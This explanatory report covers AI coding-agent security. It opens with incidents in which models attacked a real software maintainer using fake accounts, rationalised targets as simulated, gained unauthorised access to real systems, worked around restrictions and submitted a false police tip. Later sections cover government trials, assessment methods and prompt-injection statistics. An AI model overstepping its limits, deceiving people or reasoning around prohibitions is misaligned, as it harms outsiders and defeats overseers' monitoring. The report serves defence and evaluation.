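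A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some trials they let the model continue the task, with a simulator in place of the internet. In others they asked it whether an attack would be within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

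With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers then added a section prohibiting attacks, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit instruction therefore made a large difference, unlike the information about the maintainer. Such an instruction would normally appear in the user's request or the developer's standing instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably. Even so, a failure rate of about one in eight is far too high for a rule meant to protect strangers.

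Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Claude Code, although a human programmer who uses Claude Code would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested.

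The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness of the errors is good evidence for that description. A lack of ability probably doesn't explain them, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors. The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

The problem extends beyond Mythos 5. In the replays, six of seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

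Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Whether newer models behave better

The AISI researchers built 100 simulated cyber challenges to find out how common this behavior is. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, similar to the situation in July. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

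| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These rates come from hard hacking tasks with the usual filters switched off, so they don't predict how often an agent would attack someone while fixing a checkout bug. The GPT-6 Astra figure is especially hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, the model's reasoning included a correct statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

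Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training, and their caution seems right given how much awareness rose.

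The models' reasons for holding back are the most useful result for deciding how much access to give an agent. Several newer models mostly cited scope or harm, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. GPT-5.5 might therefore have gone further if the attack had been easier, so its score of zero is less reassuring than it looks. A network barrier would stop such a model regardless of what it concluded about its target.

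### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic had already found more serious incidents in its own testing. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. An outside partner had built the test environments. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected.

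Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's original search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, but missed a set in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident in the missed set.

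Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber testing. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the known cases again provides some evidence that the method works, but not much. An AI reviewer may also accept another model's faulty justifications. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's own incident, because the monitor would have accepted the model's faulty reasoning.

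The September result left room for milder cases, and Anthropic reported some on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
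- Claude got around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company did not name the organisations in its report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

Anthropic attributes most of this conduct to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely. AISI used the same word to explain the July incident. Much of a coding agent's usefulness also comes from persistence, since an agent that gave up at the first error message would fix few bugs. Training has to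 teach a model to distinguish faults it should fix from limits it should respect, though a refused request can look much the same in both cases.

### The false police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out.

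The police found the submission in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them, so no detective spent time on it.

Persistence explains this case less well than the others, because nothing in the published account suggests that a restriction had blocked Claude. The job itself was risky, since a model that makes up tasks for random live pages will eventually reach one where pressing "submit" has consequences for somebody. Copies of the pages would have served the same purpose without that risk.

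The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted.

### Late detection

The incidents differ greatly in how long they went unnoticed.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
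| Access to a real system by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR |
| Attack on the GitHub project | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |
| False police tip | 18 July | The police learned on 7 October | Anthropic told them |

AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert from general security monitoring. AISI was also lucky, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and a less conspicuous agent might have gone on for longer.

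The website's records did not identify the sender of the police tip as an AI agent, which left an audit gap on the receiving side. Anthropic keeps transcripts of what its models do, but the false tip was hard to find among hundreds of millions of records. Even a complete log does little to help a person affected by an agent if months pass before anyone reads the relevant entry.

The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, and a fixed deadline for notifying outsiders would shorten the second. AISI published its report a week after detection, having notified GitHub before publication.

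### An internet connection as a privilege

The agents at PocketOS and Amazon also caused damage without an attacker. But they damaged their own operators' systems through overly broad permissions, and least privilege would have prevented that. Mythos 5 didn't need anybody's credentials to approach the maintainer, because it could open its own accounts. Haiku 4.5 needed only a form open to the public.

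Narrowing an agent's credentials therefore does little to protect outsiders. An agent with no keys and no private data can still deceive people or send false information if it can reach the internet, so internet access is itself a privilege that someone has to grant or withhold. A company like Goldman Sachs can take an agent away from its own traders, but outsiders at risk have no such control. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no say in which websites Anthropic's test agents visited.

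Under a new rule, AISI staff must justify granting internet access for each evaluation. The institute is also building finer network controls for its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. A limited connection could, for example, let an agent download software from approved sources but not post anything.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes a classifier that blocks unexpected internet access in real time. In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for every internal evaluation.

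The suspension has two weaknesses. First, it applies only to evaluations, although the October report also covers internal use. Cutting off internet access for internal use would be much more disruptive, since Anthropic's staff presumably need agents that can look things up. Second, the evaluations behind the four most serious incidents were already supposed to run without internet access. The configuration error in those cases went unnoticed, so Anthropic has to test that each environment is really disconnected.

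Limiting internet access also makes tests somewhat less realistic. An agent that can't download a tool may fail at an attack that a criminal using the same model could complete, so the test would understate the danger. But the AISI incident shows that open access can distort results too, because an agent that spends its time on strangers isn't solving the challenge the testers want to measure.

### Criticism and replies

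Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, emphasises that Anthropic did not inform the police for months. The police said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators," they said. Anthropic was right that this tip had minimal impact, since nobody investigated it. But that was because a spam filter caught it, and a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after a false lead.

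Willison (2026) introduced AISI's August report with the words "It happened again", and stressed that the institute had run the models with their safety filters off. AISI defends this as necessary to measure what a model can do. That is reasonable, but it means the network has to provide the protection that the filters normally would. AISI acknowledges that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour and that it was too slow to reconsider open access as models improved. It had some warning, since a 21 July post listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, four days before the incident began, reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

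Anthropic first said that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That reply emphasized the test, while Anthropic's October assessment dealt much more directly with the model's conduct.

The Record reports that the run of incidents has raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (Callahan, 2026) reports that congressional sponsors of the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act said AISI's findings made their bill more urgent. If the bill is mainly about switching AI off, the July incident is an awkward example for it, because AISI could stop its agents quickly once it knew what they were doing but took up to three days to find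 out.

### Whether access has returned

There are no known reports that Anthropic has restored live internet access for its internal evaluations or set conditions for doing so. At AISI, open internet access is no longer standard in cyber tests, but staff can still request it. AISI's 1 October update describes the security changes it has made "and the work that remains", so its new controls were not complete by then.

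AISI has also been checking whether it missed earlier cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported in August that the institute had so far scanned about 40,000 past evaluation transcripts. METR is to review the July incident independently, using transcripts that AISI has agreed to share.

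## Government trials of coding assistants: what they measured

Several governments have tested AI coding tools with their own developers and published the results. Most of these trials measured whether the tools save time and whether developers like them. The largest well-documented trial, in the UK, tested coding assistants. British departments have since begun to use coding agents too, but the trial provides very little evidence about them.

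### The UK trial

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs shared digital projects for British departments, held the trial over three months, from November 2024 to February 2025. According to its report, *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), GDS offered 2,500 licences to more than 50 public sector organisations. It had compared the products on the market in July 2024 and judged GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist the most mature. Developers activated 1,100 Copilot licences and 173 Gemini licences, about half of the total.

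GDS measured time saved by asking people to estimate it. Participants chose a daily average between 0 and 120 minutes, in steps of ten. The main analysis used 424 survey responses from 31 departments. The average estimate was 56 minutes, or about an eighth of a working day, which GDS converted into 28 working days a year. Writing code and analysis accounted for 24 of the 56 minutes, reviewing for 21 and learning for 10. About 38% of users reported saving more than an hour a day, and 8% noticed no significant saving.

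Users rated the tools 6.6 out of 10 on average, and 58% would not want to go back to working without one. But according to Copilot's usage data, an average of 418 people used it each day, under 40% of those who had activated a licence. Developers accepted 15.8% of the lines of code it suggested, and only 39% of users reported committing suggested code (saving it to a project's history).

### How reliable the 56 minutes are

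GDS did not time the same tasks with and without an assistant, or compare participants with a control group of similar developers. It acknowledges that users may have been optimistic and may have counted the same saving under two tasks. It could not follow individuals from one survey to the next, and it lost the usage data for the second month. Other flaws could have made the savings look smaller. Christmas fell in the middle of the trial, some licences arrived a month late, and users who knew they would lose the tool may not have bothered to learn it properly.

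A larger problem is that the respondents may not have been typical. The 424 responses equal a third of the activated licences, and because GDS had to market the trial to departments, the people who joined were probably keener than average. A US General Services Administration evaluation of a chat tool shows how far survey respondents can differ from other employees. Usage data indicated that about 65% of employees had never used the tool, but only 26% of survey respondents said they hadn't. If everyone who didn't answer the UK survey had saved no time, the average per activated licence would fall from 56 minutes to about 19. That is surely too pessimistic, but the survey cannot establish where the true figure lies between the two, or whether respondents' own estimates were right.

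The acceptance rate alone also doesn't show how carefully developers checked the code or how useful they found it, because they can reject a suggestion without reading it by continuing to type, or accept a line and rewrite it a minute later. Greenberg's *UK Gov AI Trial* presents the rate as a sign of care, saying that engineers used only 15% of the generated code without edits because they were checking it. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, takes a low rate in its own trial to mean that users may find the suggestions less relevant or accurate.

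### Smaller trials in Singapore, Australia and the US

GovTech ran its trial earlier, from October 2023 to January 2024. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (Ng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70 developers used Copilot in their daily work and 40 answered a survey. Respondents estimated that it cut their coding time by 22% and made them 24% more productive at coding. Since they spent about half their time coding, GovTech estimated the overall gain at 12%, or 30 working days a year.

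That is very close to the UK result, but both figures are users' estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Junior developers reported the largest savings, 33% of coding time compared with 13% for lead developers, but there were only six juniors and three leads.

GovTech also asked users about security, which GDS did not report doing. Many saw no significant improvement in catching vulnerabilities, and Ng and colleagues conclude that developers may still need dedicated scanning tools. The question concerned flaws in code written with Copilot, and GovTech did not test what Copilot could access.

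In Australia, the health service of New South Wales gave an assistant called GitHealth Copilot to 38 staff. They saved around 10 hours of coding time a week on average, according to eHealth NSW's *AI in action* (2026). That is about twice the UK figure, but the group was much smaller and the announcement does not include how participants measured the time saved.

A senior official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs gave a similar figure in June 2026, saying that employees using AI tools save an average of eight hours a week on software development, MeriTalk reported. The department had designed its Copilot trial to reach many people, so it removed each tester after 90 days to free the licence for someone else (the department's *Maintaining access to GitHub Copilot as a beta tester*). In April 2024 it had to stop adding users because its own network blocked the service (the department's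 *Copilot onboarding at the VA*).

### Trials that included agents

Public results for agents are more limited, and most are demonstrations. At a showcase in March 2026, NASA teams presented their work with Copilot. One scientist, Alexey Shiklomanov, used an agent called OpenCode in the terminal. In under ten minutes, he had it analyze a project, create a publicly readable storage area in Amazon's cloud, upload a test image, generate a public link and then delete everything it had set up. NASA lists this among its success stories because the job normally takes hours.

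The same ten minutes also show that the agent's credentials let it open storage to the whole internet and delete infrastructure. NASA's account doesn't describe the login used, so it's unclear whether the agent could have deleted anything else. NASA bars Copilot users from entering personal information, export-controlled material or other controlled government information. That limits what a leak could reveal, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong thing.

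Singapore ran a more structured trial with Google for about four months from August 2025, using agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. One of their three tasks was testing software, though they are not coding agents. Testers planted dead pages, filler text and wrong links on government websites, and the agent found them. Checking an agent against known faults gives better evidence than asking users how much time they saved.

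The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) also lists the risks that emerged, most prominently prompt injection, which could lead an agent to run an attacker's code. It adds that login and permission systems built for people may have to change. The summary gives no figures on how often attacks succeeded.

UK government teams have tried agents on a narrower job, finding security flaws in public code. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes one team that used a chain of six agents, each challenging the previous one's findings. A person then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Starting with public code was sensible because there was little risk of the agents leaking anything secret.

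| Trial | Time saved | Satisfaction | Quality of the work | Credential scope, component risk or logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, assistants | Users' estimates | Survey | Not measured | Not tested |
| GovTech, assistant | Users' estimates | Survey | Users' impressions | Not tested |
| New South Wales, assistant | Average only | Comments | Comments | None reported |
| NASA, assistant and agent | Projects' own comparisons | None reported | Test coverage in one project | None reported |
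| Singapore and Google, screen agents | No figures | None reported | Planted faults | Permissions and prompt injection named as risks, without figures |

### Why results for an assistant do not carry over

Developers in the UK trial rejected about 84% of the lines Copilot suggested. Even the bad ones did no harm because nobody ran them. An agent that can run commands without approval may run a bad one before anyone reviews it.

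The trial's main safeguard was therefore the developer's judgment, and an agent can remove much of that safeguard. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on coding assistants, last updated in December 2025, also relies on developers' judgment when it tells them to commit only code they understand.

The guidance also covers risks that the trial did not measure. An assistant may invent a version number for a software package, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that number. An agent may install that package before the developer has checked it. The guidance also warns that an assistant may send its vendor any password or key in the open project. An agent poses the same risk and can also use the key.

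The benefits don't reliably carry over to agents either. An agent that works alone for an hour might save far more than 56 minutes a day, or it might produce so much code that its user spends the saved time reviewing it. A survey about code suggestions in an editor can't show which is more likely.

### A productivity trial and a security assessment

A productivity trial reports an average over ordinary days of work. In a security assessment, the assessors try to cause rare, serious failures, for instance by planting hostile instructions in a file or giving the agent a key it shouldn't use. If the agent deletes a test database once in fifty attempts, that counts as a finding, even if it saved time in the other forty-nine.

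A larger productivity trial alone would not close the gap. The GDS trial covered about 25,000 days of use, with 418 users a day over roughly 60 working days. If GDS had counted security incidents and found none, the true rate could still have been as high as one per 8,000 or so days of use, at 95% confidence. This follows from a common statistical rule that puts the upper limit at about three divided by the number of observations. Singapore has up to 8,000 developers working on government software, so if all of them used such a tool daily, that rate would mean about one incident every working day. This estimate assumes that attackers would not pay more attention to the tool as its use spread.

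In a post on its software profession, Defra (2026), the UK's environment department, reports that developers' chat and agent interactions with AI tools rose from 780 to more than 10,000 a month, a sign of how popular the tools have become. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment* examines software that connects AI models to GitHub, and warns policy makers that it is "an action engine" that lets the AI change code in government repositories. The usage count does not measure whether those changes are safe.

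### What the trials led to

None of these trials is known to have ended with a government rejecting the assistant. New South Wales is rolling its assistant out across the state health service. In the UK, the science and technology department (DSIT) said in *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* that the findings would inform decisions on wider AI adoption. The Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) offers departments advice on building a business case.

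GDS then set up the AI Engineering Lab, which it describes as building on the trial's positive results. From early 2026 the lab offered public bodies licences of up to six months for Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Amazon Q or Kiro, according to the Government Digital Service's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026). GDS calls all of these coding assistants, but Kiro is the agent that deleted a running service at Amazon. A trial of code suggestions thus helped to justify a program that also offers agents. The lab provides templates for security assessments but leaves the decision to each department. According to AI Engineering Lab's *Senior leaders and decision-makers*, it offers "configuration guidance rather than prescriptive security approval".

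Departments have taken different positions. The Ministry of Justice's *AI coding assistant strategy* approves Copilot, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Kiro for use with the ministry's own code and data. The ministry's courts service, HMCTS, also requires developers to run agents inside a container that isolates them from other projects, and forbids putting passwords or keys into prompts (*Agentic Coding*). Most engineers at the Home Office's digital unit still use Copilot in their code editor, while some are trying agents, according to the department's *Use AI tools*. Defra requires AI-written code to pass the same security checks as any other code and tells developers to stop coding tools from reading secrets. The courts service's container rule addresses a risk that GDS did not measure in its trial.

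Singapore's conditions follow more directly from its trial. Ng and colleagues had advised developers to classify code as open before using a cloud-based assistant on it, and to consider self-hosted tools for confidential code. GovTech now lets engineers use Copilot and Claude Code depending on their role and the code's sensitivity, according to its *Building better, faster* (2026).

GovTech's technology chief, Chang Sau Sheong, argues that agents make classification more important because they can write thousands of lines within minutes. He said in May 2026 that most Singaporean agencies were still experimenting with assistants, according to GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*. Like Goldman Sachs, he worries about non-technical staff building their own tools, but GovTech's response is to give them a safe way to do it.

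Singapore is adding central controls for its wider use of agents. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reports that these include blocks on deleting files and on emailing people outside government. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) describes a planned registry of agents. A ban on deleting files suits an office agent better than a coding agent, which often has to remove old code.

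The Pentagon has gone straight to procurement. It published a call for coding tools on 19 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*, eight days before the President's directive against Anthropic. The call treats editor assistants and command-line agents as separate categories and requires both to be cleared to handle sensitive data, as DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* reports. Under the call, products should also mark AI-generated code. This would fill part of the audit gap, but the labels would not record which commands an agent ran while writing the code.

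## How a security assessment of a coding agent is structured

In a security assessment of a coding agent, assessors determine what the agent can reach and try to make it fail. The assessment ends with a decision about who may use the agent, with what data and under what conditions. The government trials of coding assistants included little of this, and Alibaba has not published the "comprehensive evaluation" behind its ban on Claude Code. Official documents are a better guide to what an assessment should contain, but an assessor has to combine several of them.

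### What the official documents ask an assessor to check

*AI Coding Assistants* (2024), by the French and German cyber-security agencies ANSSI and BSI, is the earliest of these assessments. ANSSI (2024) noted on publication that many public and private organisations were already using such tools. The two agencies recommend a systematic risk analysis before an organisation introduces one. They were writing about assistants and relied on developers to check the code, but they also warned about extensions that act on a programmer's behalf and can reach internal logs or email.

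The guidance on agentic AI from six agencies in five countries, including the US cyber-security agency, which announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026), is far more detailed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners make more than a hundred recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. They set no pass mark, so two careful assessors could follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions. They also concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

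NIST, the US standards institute, maintains the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use. It plans to publish "overlays", which select and adapt these controls for particular kinds of AI. One would deal with single agents and, according to DHInsights, would cover coding assistants that can act autonomously. That could become the closest thing to an official checklist for coding agents. As of 20 October 2026, however, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed it only as a proposed use case. (The title doesn't refer to smarter-than-human machines. Since an executive order of 29 September, federal agencies have had to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

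NIST has made more progress on vocabulary. On 9 November it released a draft taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. With a shared taxonomy, an assessor can state which attacks a test covered and readers can see which it left out, but the taxonomy doesn't establish how much resistance is enough.

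The last of the main sources is FedRAMP, the US government's program for checking the security of cloud services.

| Source | Written for | Main checks for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| French and German agencies, 2024 | Coding assistants | Trust in the provider, handling of secrets, extensions, review of code |
| Six agencies, May 2026 | AI agents in general | Privileges, identity, approved components, logs, attack tests, phased rollout |
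| NIST overlay for single agents | Agents, including coding agents | Not yet published |
| NIST draft taxonomy, November 2026 | AI systems, mainly agents | Which types of attack a test covers |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services | How the provider protects its servers, accounts and customers' data |

### What FedRAMP leaves to the agency

A provider goes through one FedRAMP assessment, and every federal agency can reuse the results. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had obtained authorisation at the Moderate level through FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that relies heavily on automated evidence. It said agencies would get access to Codex "soon". *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November Perplexity became the first company to complete the full 20x process at Class C, which roughly corresponds to the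 old Moderate level, so OpenAI presumably went through an earlier phase of the program.

FedRAMP requires AI services that want priority treatment to offer features such as single sign-on and role-based access. They must also guarantee that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission. These requirements address part of the vendor risk but don't test how an agent behaves. Nextgov/FCW's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024) reported that when FedRAMP began collecting descriptions of AI models that year, it said the purpose was "not to assess the performance of the AI capability".

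*RFC-0010 Scope Interpretation Technical Assistance* explains that FedRAMP does not cover systems that a single agency operates and configures for itself. An agency that connects an authorised coding agent to its own repositories and databases therefore has to assess that connection itself. FedRAMP's evidence covers how OpenAI protects prompts on its servers, but not whether a programmer's laptop holds a key to the payroll database.

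### Inventory and data flows

The documents don't prescribe a single order of work, but an assessor needs to know which agents are running before judging the risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a registry that gives each agent its own identity and a set of authorised roles. Operators should regularly check the registry against the agents actually running, and block any agent or key that isn't in it.

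Some agents have their own keys, but others run under a developer's login, so the inventory has to start with the software on people's machines and with network traffic to AI vendors. It also has to record versions and settings, since a product name alone may not identify an agent.

Next, the assessor traces what data leaves the organisation. ANSSI and BSI advise checking whether the contract lets the provider train on customers' data. They also want providers to make clear what the coding tool adds to a prompt, because users may not see it. The two agencies count detailed descriptions of servers and networks as sensitive, along with passwords. Many projects store those descriptions as code, which a coding agent will read during ordinary work.

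An assessor can also record the program's traffic in a test environment and compare it with the contract. This catches large, obvious transfers, but it might well have missed the hidden marker in Claude Code, an unusual apostrophe that is easy to overlook in a long prompt.

The assessor also lists every place where text written by outsiders can reach the agent, such as bug reports, web pages and the documentation of software packages. If the agent meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, the organisation can remove one before paying for testing.

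### Credentials and components

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend limiting each agent to the exact resources, operations and times it needs, with credentials that expire when the job ends. The best way to check this is for the assessor to log in with the agent's credentials and try the forbidden actions directly, without the model. If the token can delete a storage volume, as the one at PocketOS could, its scope includes deletion, however often the model declines to do it.

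Some systems check permissions only when an agent starts, so an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed. To test for this, an assessor can withdraw a permission during a session and see whether the agent can still use it.

An assessment also covers who may give the agent instructions. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives an agent broad rights to install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time, and the agent does both, because it has the right to delete logs even though the insider does not. A team that shares one coding agent has the same problem if its members have different rights.

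For components, the agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions. They also point out that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker can get an agent to choose a malicious tool by describing it persuasively. Someone should read the description of every tool an agent can find.

Generated code can also import packages that don't exist. ANSSI and BSI cite an experiment in which 16 models wrote 576,000 code samples that imported 2.23 million packages, 19.7% of which did not exist. Attackers can exploit invented names just as they exploit invented version numbers. The rate varied a lot between models, and those models are long out of date, so 19.7% is a poor guide to current agents. The check is still worth making because it takes little effort. An assessor tells the agent to install an unapproved package and confirms that the installation fails.

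### Logs and the ability to stop an agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording prompts, tool calls, decisions and privilege changes, and having a person review any request to delete logs. But they warn that agents produce long, repetitive records and that some tools act outside the monitored system.

A practical test of the audit records is to give the agent a job that involves a second agent and an outside service, then have a colleague who didn't watch reconstruct the job from the records alone. Any step the colleague can't attribute is an audit gap.

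In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but think the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The practices include checking that the monitors themselves work, preserving evidence, and verifying containment before an agent resumes.

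Their definition of a "control incident" is narrower than an ordinary employer needs. It covers significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker asked for. The deletion at PocketOS would probably count, but a successful prompt injection would not, so an organisation that uses the definition in its own response plan has to add prompt injection.

The assessor can also rehearse an incident by starting some harmless but forbidden activity without telling the monitoring staff. The assessor then measures how long it takes for someone to notice and how long after that the agent stops. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, noticing took up to three days and stopping the agent took no more than an hour.

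### Measuring resistance to prompt injection

In an injection test, the user gives the agent a legitimate job, and the testers plant instructions for a harmful task in the material for that job. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the harmful task. Testers should also record whether the agent finishes the legitimate job, because an agent that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

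CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the best-known official experiment, which dates from January 2025. CAISI, a center within NIST, tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking.

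The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the office tasks. On the tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, though the testers had designed them using only office tasks.

The model is obsolete, so neither percentage describes a current agent. The comparison is still relevant to test design, because an assessor who used only known attacks would have understated the danger by a factor of seven.

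CAISI also compared five planted tasks of very different severity. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Others were to run a malicious script, and to steal files, delete the originals and email a ransom note. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The malicious script, which matters most for a coding agent, combined a high success rate with severe consequences. An assessor should therefore report each task separately.

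The largest test since then was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 advanced models, in scenarios that included coding agents. Every model was hijacked at least once, but there were an average of roughly 19,000 attempts per model, so a model could have been hijacked once and still have resisted nearly every attempt.

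Three other findings are more useful to an assessor:

- The models differed sharply in how many successful attacks people found.
- More capable models were not consistently more resistant, so an assessor can't infer security from general ability.
- Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Testers who collect attacks against the hardest targets can reuse them widely.

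CAISI's account doesn't give separate success rates for coding agents or individual models, so a buyer can't use it to choose between products. Developers have also released newer models since the competition. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that attackers could hijack DeepSeek's models more easily than leading American ones, getting them to send phishing emails, run malware and give away login details. That is a technical reason for caution about DeepSeek, separate from the hidden malware that reportedly worried the officials behind the federal removal order.

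### How many attempts are enough

A low success rate can still be dangerous, because planting text takes little effort and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
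|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula should be applied to one task at a time, not to an average across tasks. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Applied to the 57% average, the formula would have predicted almost exactly 100%. It fails there because the tasks were so different from each other. For instance, if one of five attacks never works, the average can't rise above 80% however many times the attacks are repeated.

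Testers often see no successful attempts, and then they need an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% confidence upper limit of about 3/*n*. After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

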